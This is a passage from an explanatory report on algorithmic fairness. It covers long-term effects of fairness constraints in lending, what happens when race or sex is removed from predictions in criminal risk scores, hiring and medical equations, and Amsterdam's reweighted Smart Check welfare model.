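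When defaults cost a bank more, it lends more cautiously, and group B's cut-off can rise further before group A's falls below two thirds. That limit for group B is 83% when a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, and 96% when it costs ten times as much.

Equal opportunity is often safer than demographic parity because it can require far fewer loans to a group with a lower base rate, as in the earlier example of two groups with 80% recall. Liu and colleagues proved that equal opportunity can help a group in cases where demographic parity does active harm. Their proof covers two groups whose score distributions have the same shape, but with lower scores in one group. It also assumes that lending to everyone above the lower-scoring group's average would raise that group's score.

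Equal opportunity can also make the bank lend too much to the disadvantaged group. It can even make the bank lend less to that group than it would for profit alone, if profit-only lending already reaches a larger share of that group's repayers than of the other group's. This can happen when the disadvantaged group has some very safe borrowers and many risky ones. In other cases, demographic parity helps the group and equal opportunity harms it.

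### The experiment with 2003 credit scores

Liu and colleagues tested their theory on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. The data included how often people at each score fell at least 90 days behind on a debt over the next 18 to 24 months. They used these data for the score distributions and repayment rates of black and white people, and treated black people as 18% of the population.

When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the black group's average score. Equal opportunity and profit-only lending did not, and their effects were similar. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the three policies lowered the group's average score. Liu and colleagues suggest that fairness rules may work better for the minority when defaults cost more, because profit-only lending is then further from what would help borrowers.

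This experiment uses real repayment rates but simulates the harm by assuming that borrowers gain 75 points for repaying and lose 150 for defaulting. Different assumptions can change the result. If repaying added 150 points, the borrowers' break-even point would fall to 50%. If it added 37.5, the break-even point would rise to 80%, the same as the bank's, and every loan beyond those a bank would make for profit alone would lower the borrower's expected score.

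Liu and colleagues propose that a bank able to predict these changes could maximise the disadvantaged group's average gain instead of aiming for equality, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up. In the example, it would lend to everyone with at least a 75% chance of repaying, which would halve its profit from the group. But the bank has few repayment records for the kind of people a new policy would add. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) reports that in simulated lending, this gap in the data can make fairness methods behave like a method with no fairness rule, so that they fail to correct unfairness in the whole population.

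### When the lender underestimates a group

The results so far assume that the bank's scores are accurate. Suppose instead that the bank underestimates everyone in the group of 100, so that, for example, people with a 90% chance of repaying appear to have a 75% chance. Under profit-only lending, the bank now gives the group no loans, and the group's average score doesn't change. Every selection rate up to 40% is then better for the group than profit-only lending, including the 40% rate that did relative harm when the bank's estimates were accurate.

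Underestimating a group's creditworthiness also makes active harm less likely. Liu and colleagues proved that a bank that does this lends to the group less, whether it only maximizes profit or must also satisfy demographic parity. The same holds under equal opportunity if the errors also make the bank underestimate its recall in that group. A fairness constraint therefore has more potential to help a group, and less to harm it, when the lender's data are biased against the group than when they are accurate.

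This does not necessarily protect minorities in general, because the less precise scores that Blattner and Nelson found for minority applicants can be too high as well as too low.

### The people whom the bank refuses

The model also leaves an applicant's credit score unchanged after a refusal, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a refusal can lower it slightly in practice. If the drop is five points, a loan is better than a refusal for anyone with more than a 64% chance of repaying, rather than 67%. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses a drop of 50 points in its main simulations. That would lower the break-even point to 44%, so many of the loans that look harmful in the original model would be better than a refusal.

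The balance is different again in medicine. Valdrighi and colleagues give the example of a treatment that does no harm when it fails, while untreated patients get worse. Selecting too many people for such a treatment wastes some of it but harms none of them.

A refusal may also be harder for some groups to overcome than for others. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, measured how much rejected mortgage applicants would have to change, for example in their income or debts, before a model approved them. Women needed larger changes than men even when the model satisfied standard fairness criteria. Penalizing this difference during training cut it by more than half, with modest changes in the predictions. The study used real mortgage data, but it measured only the changes needed for a model's approval, so it does not show whether women took longer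 to get a loan.

### When a fairer policy is better for the lender too

Valdrighi and colleagues ask whether a lender that ignores fairness can end up worse off once its decisions have changed its customers' scores. They assume that a default costs the lender five times what a repaid loan earns, so the lender breaks even on average when an applicant has an 83% chance of repaying. If such an applicant repays, their score rises and the next loan to them is profitable. If they default, the lender refuses them next time and loses nothing more. Lending to people slightly below the break-even point can therefore be profitable in the long run.

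They proved that, under conditions like these, giving fairness little or no weight is never the best choice, because some fairer policy lowers at least one of the lender's loss and the measured unfairness without raising the other. The proof is simplest when fairness means reducing the refusal rate of whichever group has the higher one, since this never requires refusing more people in the other group. If fairness means equal refusal rates, the lender may also refuse more people in the better-off group, and the gain from one group has to outweigh the loss from the other.

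Their simulation used the same 2003 credit data. When the aim was to help the worse-off group and repayment was worth 75 points, every fairness weight below about 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1, was worse than some higher weight. At 0.19, the cut-off score for Black applicants had fallen from about 655 to about 580, and the cut-off for white applicants had not changed. When the aim was equal refusal rates, the lender did best by ignoring fairness, because pursuing that aim lost it too many profitable white customers.

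This tempers the 2018 results but doesn't overturn them. Valdrighi and colleagues measured unfairness by refusal rates, so a lower figure doesn't show that the new borrowers benefited. With the same gains and losses as before, and assuming refusal leaves scores unchanged, a loan raises a borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment is above 67%. Wider lending can help both lenders and borrowers when that chance is between 67% and 83%, but below 67% it lowers borrowers' expected scores even if refusal rates improve.

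A lender can also mistake harm for success. In another of their simulations, repaying a loan added nothing to a person's score and defaulting lowered it by 150 points. As the lender gave more weight to fairness, Black applicants became less likely to repay, yet the lender's accuracy improved. People who had defaulted now had low scores, so refusing them counted as a correct decision. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish between learning (predicting the existing population well) and steering (changing the population so that predictions become more accurate). An audit that measures only accuracy after the model's launch cannot show which of the two improved it.

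### Many rounds of lending

These results all cover a single round of changes, and a rule that looks safe over one round may not stay safe over many. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes Google simulations that extended the lending problem of Liu and colleagues to 100 steps. Equal opportunity led the bank to lend too much to the disadvantaged group. The gap in credit scores grew wider than under profit-only lending, but the group also received significantly more loans. Whether the group was worse off depends on how much a loan is worth compared with a good score, which the simulation cannot show.

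Equal recall in every round also does not guarantee equal recall overall. Suppose recall is 50% for both groups in one year and 90% in the next. Group A has 100 applicants who would repay in the first year and 300 in the second, while group B has 300 in the first and 100 in the second. Over the two years, recall is 80% in group A and 60% in group B.

The long-run result depends heavily on how people respond to being approved. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) models two opposing effects. A loan may help people qualify again, or approval may leave them less motivated to stay qualified. Suppose 40% of a group can repay. If 90% of those people remain able to repay each year and 20% of the others become able to, the share rises towards 67%. With 80% and 10%, it falls towards 33%. Zhang and colleagues proved that such a process always has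 at least one point where it can settle. They also found that the same fairness rule can narrow the gap between groups in one situation and widen it in another.

Demographic parity has a mixed record in these models. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, found that it can break an equality that would otherwise have lasted. It can also restore equality, but the groups may then settle at a worse level of qualification, which resembles levelling down. In some other models, accurate decisions keep a poorer group poor indefinitely, and demographic parity is the only common fairness criterion that breaks the cycle.

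A newer simulation suggests that lenders should target the outcome itself. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) simulated 12,000 men and 12,000 women in *Simulating Eutopia*, using US census data in which men start out wealthier. In the simulation, groups apply for more loans if they are wealthier or have recently had loans approved. The table gives average results for a lender that accounts for these responses.

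| What the lender pursues | Final wealth gap | Profit (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 1,181 | 7.50 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal recall | 1,087 | 7.44 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal wealth | 47 | 4.91 |

The lender soon equalised recall, after which the penalty had no effect. Men went on to file four times as many applications as women, and the share of women who received loans fell to 1.8%. The wealth gap was still slightly smaller than under profit-only lending, so the rule mostly failed to prevent harm that would have occurred without it, although Palit and colleagues present the result as long-term harm from a fairness rule.

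The simulation also can't test whether excessive lending hurts borrowers, because borrowers lose nothing in it when they default, which favours any policy that approves more people. Even so, targeting wealth did not always work. With a simpler learning method that ignored how people respond, the same penalty overcorrected, and women's wealth grew about five times as fast as men's.

Policies with long-run aims may also look unfair at first. In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023), simulated policies eventually brought the groups' chances of getting and repaying a loan close together, but the differences were large for the first 20 steps. A lender would have only a forecast to justify those early decisions to applicants and regulators.

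### Does fair lending deepen economic divides?

Critics who say bias mitigation widens economic divides can point to a sound mechanism. If a rule makes lenders approve many people who are likely to default, those people end up with worse credit and pay more for later loans, or can't get them. The proofs show that this can happen, and the simulation with 2003 credit scores makes it plausible that demographic parity would cause it when the minority is small and the bank is not very cautious. Fang and colleagues cite another theoretical risk, that requiring equal impact can leave everyone worse off by weakening firms' incentive to invest in accurate models.

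There is much less evidence from real lending. The studies here use real credit scores, mortgage applications or census records, but none follows borrowers before and after a lender adopts a fairness rule. Palit and colleagues explain why such evidence is hard to get. An ordinary credit dataset records outcomes under one approval policy, and a live trial of long-term harm would require using rules that the researchers expect to fail, which is hard to justify ethically or under fair-lending law. The rules that do the most damage in theory may also be rare in practice, since separate cut-offs for each group can be unlawful in lending.

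Lending without a fairness rule can widen divides too. In Palit and colleagues' simulation, profit-only lending left a larger wealth gap than any of the fairness penalties in the table. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* describes a simulation in which applicants give up after repeated unjust refusals. Without a fairness rule, lending appeared to become fairer over time because disadvantaged people had stopped applying.

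The claim that fair lending usually deepens economic divides is therefore unproven. A lender that already uses a fairness rule could test the claim without a risky experiment by comparing the later credit records of applicants just above and just below its cut-off.

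## Removing race and sex from predictions

The simplest correction for bias is to hide the protected characteristic. Lenders leave race out of their credit models, and some employers take names off job applications. Both practices follow a principle that legal scholars call anti-classification, which holds that two people who differ only in race or sex should get the same decision.

Removing race and sex from a model's inputs can fail because other inputs act as proxies for them and bring the old disparity back. It can also fail in the opposite way, when the same inputs mean different things for different groups and a model with no information about group membership misjudges people in those groups.

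### One formula for both failures

Take everyone who has the same permitted inputs, *x*. A well-trained model that lacks the group can only predict their average:

*blind prediction at x = (A's share of people with x × A's rate at x) + (B's share × B's rate at x)*

Suppose a bank lends in two districts. North has 90 people from group A and 10 from group B, and South has the reverse. In the bank's records, 80% of group A and 60% of group B repaid, wherever they lived. A model that uses both group and district predicts an 80% chance of repayment for anyone in group A and 60% for anyone in group B. If group is removed, the model predicts 78% for everyone in North and 62% for everyone in South.

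The average prediction is now 76.4% for group A and 63.6% for group B, so deleting the group variable has cut the gap from 20 points to about 13. The district, which had no bearing on repayment, now changes the prediction by 16 points. For the ten members of group A who live in South, the prediction has dropped from 80% to 62%.

If the 60% figure is wrong, perhaps because the bank recorded group B's late payments more strictly, most of the error remains after the deletion. If the figure is right, the deletion narrows the gap but makes the model less accurate.

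Deleting the district too would not help the bank much. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that nearly every commonly used input correlates to some degree with a protected characteristic, and that some strongly correlated inputs, such as education in hiring, are legitimate. Withholding information can even be a way to discriminate. A bank that scored applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring their income and credit history, could turn away creditworthy minority applicants in riskier areas. Its scores would still pass a calibration test if people of all races defaulted at similar rates within each neighbourhood.

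### How much of a gap proxies carry

In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026), an independent researcher, measured how much disparity remains after a correction for sex, race and age. Barach trained a simple model on US census records as a stand-in for hiring software, counting an income above $50,000 as a successful application. The impact ratio was 0.08 for women and 0.39 for non-white people. Barach then rescored everyone as if they belonged to the favoured group on all three traits, and reversed each decision that changed. One rejected applicant's score rose from 28 to 66.

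The impact ratio rose to 0.45 for women and 0.58 for non-white people, still well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Education and weekly working hours, which differ between the groups, accounted for the rest of the gap.

In the census records, 10.9% of women and 30.4% of men earned over $50,000, a ratio of 0.36. The original model had exaggerated this gap, and the corrected model shrank it slightly. Whether the remaining gap is unfair depends on whether the employer has a good reason to care about past working hours. The test was also favourable to blindness, because the model had learned how much weight to give hours and education while it still had sex as an input. A model trained without that input could give hours some of the weight that sex would have had, just as the bank's model did with the district.

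A proxy can also enter through the outcome a model predicts. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* describes a program that US health systems used to find patients with complex needs. The program measured how ill people were by their past use of health care. Black patients had used less care than equally ill white patients, so some of them appeared ineligible for extra help despite being sicker. Removing race from the inputs does not correct this kind of error.

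### Scores that overstate women's risk

The COMPAS reoffending scores don't take sex into account, and they overstated women's risk relative to men's in Broward County, Florida. Corbett-Davies and Goel compared the scores with whether defendants there reoffended. Among people with a score of seven, more than 60% of the men reoffended, but fewer than 50% of the women did. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five, and the gap was about two points across the whole range of scores.

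The formula shows why the error is larger for the smaller group. If women make up a fifth of the people with a given score, and 45% of the women and 62% of the men reoffend, the blind prediction is 58.6% for both. That overstates the women's risk by nearly 14 points and understates the men's by about three.

A judge who applies one cut-off to such scores will detain some women who are less dangerous than men the judge releases. Corbett-Davies and Goel write that judges could detain fewer people, particularly women, without reducing public safety if the model included sex. Some judges already mentally discount women's scores. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women, and in 2016 its Supreme Court accepted this in *State v. Loomis* because it makes the scores more accurate. The court considered only whether the practice denied the defendant due process, not whether it violated equal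 protection.

A sex-neutral tool raises a woman's score because of what men have done. A sex-specific tool also raises a man's score because of what other men have done, and he can fairly object to that, but the increase is smaller.

A more serious difficulty is that the data record arrests and charges, not crimes. If police were less likely to arrest women than men for the same conduct, part of the recorded gap between the sexes would reflect policing rather than behaviour. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that police arrest black and white people at different rates for the same minor drug offences, so a model can overstate black defendants' risk. They suggest predicting violent offences instead, for which the records are probably less skewed. The case for using a protected characteristic therefore depends on the quality of the outcome data, and in criminal justice it is weaker for race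 than for sex.

### Predict with race, then choose the threshold

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that blinding a model to race is misguided even for people who care a great deal about equity. A college might want students who will earn good grades and also want to admit more Black students. However many Black students it admits, it will want the ones most likely to do well, and the same goes for everyone else. It therefore needs the most accurate ranking within each group, as would a college with no interest in diversity. Both colleges should make their predictions the same way, and the one that cares about equity should act on that concern when it uses them, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group.

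Including race can improve a model's ranking of college applicants because a test score doesn't mean the same thing for everyone. Inside Higher Ed (2023) gives the example of two applicants who both score 1400 on the SAT, one on the first attempt without preparation and the other on the third after weekly tutoring. Kleinberg and colleagues tested the idea with data from a national study of US students that began in 1988, building models that predicted college grades with and without race. Using the model with race to select students produced a more diverse class with fewer students who went on to earn low grades.

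That result comes from a simulation with old data, and a Supreme Court ruling in June 2023 has largely prevented US colleges from trying the approach. The simulation also treats college grades as accurate. If lecturers mark one group too harshly, more accurate predictions of grades will reflect that bias more closely.

People often ask for training data that represent every group and also for models that ignore group membership. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that these demands are in tension. If race and sex added no information to the other inputs, a model trained only on white men would work for everybody, given enough data. Representative data matter most when the groups differ, which is also when leaving out group membership does the most damage.

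### Anonymous job applications in France

People who lack information about a group can misjudge it too. In 2006 France passed a law requiring employers to use anonymous résumés, but never enforced it. Instead, the public employment service ran an experiment in 2010 and 2011, which *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluates. About 1,000 firms took part, 62% of those invited. An employment agent picked suitable applicants for each vacancy, and a lottery then decided whether the firm received their full résumés or versions without name, address, sex, nationality, photograph, age and family details.

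J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)* reports that anonymous résumés hurt minority candidates. Firms that received complete résumés interviewed minority candidates at a rate 2.4 percentage points below that of other candidates. With anonymous résumés, the gap was 13 points. The gap in hiring widened by 3.7 points. The number of interviews per vacancy stayed the same, so other candidates got the interviews that minority candidates lost.

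Behaghel and colleagues offer two explanations. First, firms could refuse to take part, and those that agreed had been more willing than the others to interview minority candidates. Anonymity stopped them from deliberately favoring those candidates. Second, these firms had been more forgiving of gaps in a minority candidate's work history, presumably because they knew how hard it was for minority candidates to find steady work. Without names, recruiters could no longer make that allowance, which led to the same error that occurs with a sex-neutral risk score.

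France dropped the policy in 2015, although the experiment provided little evidence about firms that discriminate, since few of them would have volunteered. IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, a review of trials in Europe, Canada and Australia, calls the French result an important exception. In most trials, minority and majority candidates who applied anonymously got interviews at similar rates. There is less evidence on job offers. In Gothenburg, Sweden, anonymity led to more job offers for women but not for migrants. At one European research institute, anonymity reduced the number of women invited to interview, because the institute had been favouring them.

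The City of Helsinki hired more applicants with foreign names when it made anonymous hiring compulsory for some jobs. *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot* (Kanninen and Kiviholma) found no effect on wages or on how long people stayed. It also found that managers who could choose whether to hire anonymously did not choose at random, which may explain the French result. Hiding applicants' identities helps them when the employer would otherwise discriminate against them, but harms them when the employer would have used the information to be fairer. A government that relies on volunteers will mostly recruit employers of the second kind.

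### The kidney equation and the transplant queue

Medicine has the longest record of adding race to predictions and later removing it. Most of the tools are statistical formulas with a few inputs, not AI systems that learn from a hospital's records. But researchers fit these formulas to patient data much as engineers fit a model, and the same problems arise.

Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from the blood's level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. A higher level gives a lower estimate, known as eGFR. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh et al., 2026) traces the adjustment for race to a 1999 equation, whose creators reasoned that Black people have more muscle on average. The adjustment raised every Black patient's result by 21% in that equation and by 16% in a later one.

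In the US, a patient can join the waiting list for a kidney once eGFR falls to 20. The race term multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.16, so a patient with an unadjusted eGFR of 18 received a result of 20.9 and did not qualify. That patient had to wait until the unadjusted figure fell to about 17. The race term had a statistical rationale, but it delayed care for a group that already had high rates of kidney failure.

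A task force of two US kidney organisations recommended a new equation without race in 2021. The national transplant network began requiring race-free calculation in July 2022 to make access more equitable for Black candidates (OPTN, 2024). From January 2023, transplant centres also had to search their records and restore the waiting time people had lost under the old equation. Good Morning America reported on a woman whose place in the queue was backdated from April 2019 to 2015.

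Obayemi and colleagues followed what happened at a large Chicago centre with 274 Black patients who might be owed time.

| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Gained waiting time | 109 |
| No qualifying laboratory results in the centre's records | 104 |
| Already off the list | 26 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

The 109 gained 2.7 years on average, though half gained 1.7 years or less. By July 2024, 27 of them had a new kidney. The largest group of those who missed out had no qualifying blood tests in the centre's own records. Obayemi and colleagues think many Black patients have results elsewhere, for example in emergency departments or independent laboratories, but that transplant centres struggle to obtain these results.

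National figures show a similar pattern. BlackDoctor's *Correcting Race-Based Kidney Equations Led to More Kidney Transplants for Black Candidates* describes a study of 181,314 transplant candidates between January 2022 and June 2025. More than 21,000 Black candidates got waiting time back, and the American Kidney Fund reports that the policy was associated with about five more transplants for every 1,000 listings of Black patients. The study compared rates before and after the policy began, so other changes in those years may have contributed to the increase.

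Donated kidneys are scarce, so moving one person up the queue moves others down. According to Particle.news' *OPTN Lookback to Fix Race-Based Kidney Test Boosted Black Transplants*, the transplant rate for other candidates did not change significantly, but the study could easily have missed a small loss. It had more than twice as many non-Black candidates as Black ones, so even if every extra transplant would otherwise have gone to a non-Black candidate, their rate would have fallen by only about 2.4 per 1,000. If non-Black candidates did lose places, it was because the old equation had wrongly put them ahead.

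The new equation also has errors. In 2021, Inker and colleagues, who developed it, compared both equations with direct measurements of kidney function. The old equation overestimated Black patients' function by about four units and was nearly right for everyone else. The new one underestimates it by about four units in Black patients and overestimates it by about four in others. This is the averaging effect again, because without race the equation gives estimates that fall between those suited to each group. An underestimate helps a Black patient who needs a transplant, but it can also lead a doctor to withhold a drug that the patient's kidneys could clear, or to turn the patient down as a donor. For other patients, an overestimate can delay diagnosis.

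### Lung function, where the same change helps and hurts

To test a patient's lungs, a technician measures how much air the patient can blow out and compares it with a normal value for someone of the same age, height and sex. Until recently the normal value also depended on race and was lower for Black people. Defenders of this adjustment pointed to average differences between healthy people of different races. Critics replied that poverty and polluted air could cause such differences, and that treating them as normal would hide the damage. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended reference values that don't depend on race.

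*Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (Diao et al., 2024) estimated the effects of removing race from these equations in the US. Diagnoses of nonobstructive lung impairment would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among white people. Yearly disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans.

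Removing race from lung-function predictions makes Black patients' results look worse, which helps them only where poor lung function qualifies a person for benefits. It would disqualify more Black applicants from jobs that require good lungs, such as firefighting. Surgeons also hesitate to remove part of a lung from a patient who breathes poorly. When Bonner and colleagues (2023) showed surgeons a hypothetical Black patient with lung cancer, those who saw race-free results were less likely to recommend the standard operation than those who saw race-adjusted results for the same patient.

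Diao and colleagues found that the two sets of values predict symptoms, illness and death about equally well, so accuracy doesn't settle which set to use. Employers and surgeons can avoid much of the harm by changing their cut-offs, which they chose for the old scale. The estimates are based on the cut-offs staying the same.

### Family history and bowel cancer

Including a race term in bowel cancer predictions raises the predicted risk for Black patients. Doctors ask whether a close relative has had the disease because a family history usually means a higher risk. But the answer is less reliable for Black patients, because they may not know their family history or their doctors may not have asked about it.

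*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern US, 69% of them Black. Black participants developed bowel cancer slightly more often than white participants over ten years (1.5% against 1.3%), but they were less likely to report a family history (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among white participants but made no detectable difference among Black participants.

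They then built two versions of a risk model. In the version without race, a family history raised everyone's odds by 26%. In the version with race, it raised the odds by 80% for white people and 2% for Black people, and Black people without a known family history had 38% higher odds than comparable white people. Including race corrected the first version's tendency to underestimate Black participants' risk and overestimate white participants' risk.

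If a clinic screened the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, Black people would make up 66.1% of those screened under the race-blind model and 74.4% under the model that includes race. In Zink and colleagues' test set, which was half of the data, including race would mean screening about 1,600 more Black participants and about 1,600 fewer white ones.

Neither model predicts cancer well. The AUC was 60.6% for the blind model and 61.3% for the race-adjusted one, compared with 50% for guessing. No clinic used either model to choose patients, and US guidelines already recommend screening for everyone from the age of 45.

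Missing family histories can't be the whole explanation, either. Suppose a true family history multiplies the risk by 1.8, and that 20 in every 100 Black patients have one but only six report it. The other 14 raise the average risk among patients who report no history by about 12%. A reported history would still multiply the risk by 1.6, well above the range that fits the data for Black participants. Some reports may be wrong, for instance about which cancer a relative had, and screening may differ too. Zink and colleagues checked several such possibilities and still found a family history more informative for white participants. The race term improves the predictions whatever the cause, but a clinic would need to know the cause to fix the underlying problem.

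### Replacing race with a better measurement

A strong argument against race terms is that race is a social category, and a formula that treats it as a yes-or-no biological fact makes the same adjustment for people with very different ancestry, diets and physiques. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) reports the view that race correction generally lacks a sound scientific basis. In October 2024 the US transplant network removed the donor's race from the index used to rate donated kidneys, partly because race is an imprecise proxy for genetic variation, as *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* explains.

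A related concern is that including race in a formula leads doctors to mistake a social difference for a biological one. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023) describes both this concern and the opposite one, that leaving race out will make predictions worse for everyone, and most of all for minorities. Both concerns can be valid, but for different formulas. In the kidney equation, race was a proxy for muscle mass, which varies greatly within every race. In the bowel cancer model, race is partly a proxy for how well a clinic has recorded a patient's history, which is clearly not a biological trait.

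In either case, it is better to measure what race stands in for. Laboratories can test for cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle than creatinine does. When researchers added it to the kidney equation in 2012, the race adjustment fell from 16% to 8%. Inker and colleagues found that a race-free equation using both substances was more accurate than one using creatinine alone, with smaller differences between Black patients and others. For bowel cancer, this would mean taking every patient's family history with the same care.

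Better measurements cost money and take time, so hospitals need a formula to use in the meantime. They can compare each version of a formula with directly measured outcomes in each group, as Inker and colleagues did for kidney function, and check whether a higher score gets patients treatment or keeps them from it. Zink and colleagues warn that a race term can also make predictions worse when there are too few data to estimate it reliably, or when the recorded outcome is biased, as it was for the program that treated low use of health care as a sign of good health.

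## Bias that moves to other groups and individuals

Amsterdam left sex, nationality and age out of a model that screened welfare applications. The model still wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants, so the city changed how much each past case counted in training. In live use in 2023, the corrected model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often instead.

A bias correction can shift errors onto another group, onto people who belong to two groups at once, or from one individual to another for no visible reason. Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, is an unusually well-documented case because the city gave journalists several versions of it and ran tests for them on records it could not legally share.

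### What Smart Check was for

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews each application for benefits and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. The investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of cases, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find more errors among those it did investigate, and avoid bias. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

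The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The designers tried to avoid proxies for ethnicity, such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. An employee there first checked whether each one needed investigating, according to *Researchworthiness*, the model's official entry in the Algorithm Register.

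Amsterdam trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, so the model could learn any bias in caseworkers' earlier suspicions. The city admitted that the label the model learned to predict, "investigation-worthy", was also open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had that label, but caseworkers flagged about 7% of people in practice, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

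### The measure the city chose

The city decided to equalise the false positive share, which is the number of wrongly flagged people divided by everyone in the group. This is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which divides the same number by only those people who needed no investigation. The two are related as follows:

*false positive share = false positive rate × share of the group who need no investigation*

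Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last.

The formula implies that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch ones needed no investigation. If the city had cut the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones. The city chose its measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups, but people who had done nothing wrong would still have faced a higher risk of suspicion if they were not Dutch.

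### How the city corrected the model

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, made more errors against women and Dutch nationals.

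The city responded by reweighting the training data. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, describe the standard formula:

*weight = number of cases expected if group and outcome were unrelated ÷ actual number of cases*

Suppose the records contain 500 Western and 500 non-Western applicants, and investigators found problems with 200 and 300 of them respectively.

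| Past cases | Actual | Expected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, problem found | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |
| Western, no problem | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, problem found | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, no problem | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |

With these weights, half of each group appears to have had a problem, so nationality no longer predicts the outcome. Amsterdam raised and lowered its weights in the same pattern. On the earlier applications, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

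The city then ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model in the 2023 pilot. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were also wrongly flagged more often than others. Lighthouse Reports adds that the number of investigations mostly increased, while the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account, in which false positives fell, the model seemed to outperform the old method, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The city ended the pilot in November 2023 because it could not rule out discrimination. It had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

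### Did reweighting cause the reversal?

Reweighting probably contributed to the change for Dutch nationals, since it raises the scores of groups with fewer recorded problems. But on the earlier applications it had produced near-equality, not a reversal, so something else about the pilot must also have differed, such as the applicants, the employees' judgement of which flags were justified, or luck.

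Reweighting is even less likely to explain the change for women. The city did not use sex to set the weights, and when it tested the reweighted model on the earlier applications, men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

Chance could explain much of the gap between women and men. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, or about 22% more women than men. A gap at least that large would appear about 15% of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike. The true counts may differ, but a pilot of this size could easily leave a bias analysis inconclusive.

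Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, which is plausible for a model trained on data in which most people had a problem. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations. But the low threshold does not readily explain why errors shifted towards Dutch nationals, because everyone faced the same threshold.

The journalists compared the reweighted model's results on the pilot applications with the original model's results on earlier ones, so both the model and the applicants changed. A better test would be to score the pilot applications with both versions. If the original model also flagged too many women and Dutch nationals in that test, reweighting would not be the cause.

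Simulations show that reweighting can reverse a gap between groups even when the population stays the same. Ionescu and colleagues trained a decision tree, which sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions, on data where a minority had a higher rate of some event. Before reweighting, the share of true cases the tree missed differed by only 0.3 percentage points between the groups. Afterwards, it differed by 4.3 points in the opposite direction.

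The evidence that reweighting hurt parents in Amsterdam is stronger, because it comes from comparing the model before and after the correction. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting widened the gap. Smart Check had no information about nationality, so reweighting could lower migrants' scores only by changing how the model used inputs such as assets and addresses. Any such change also affects other people with similar assets or addresses, which may be how reweighting hurt parents. The city had not checked for bias against people with children.

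Amsterdam returned to caseworkers when it abandoned Smart Check. According to the city's own analysis, they were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, so the pilot's errors may have been no worse for these groups than theirs.

### Small groups bear more of the cost

Ionescu and colleagues also worked out which groups lose most from reweighting. They created data in which all the recorded outcomes were correct and repeated each simulation 3,000 times. For a simple model that includes group membership, reweighting shifts every prediction in a group by the same amount:

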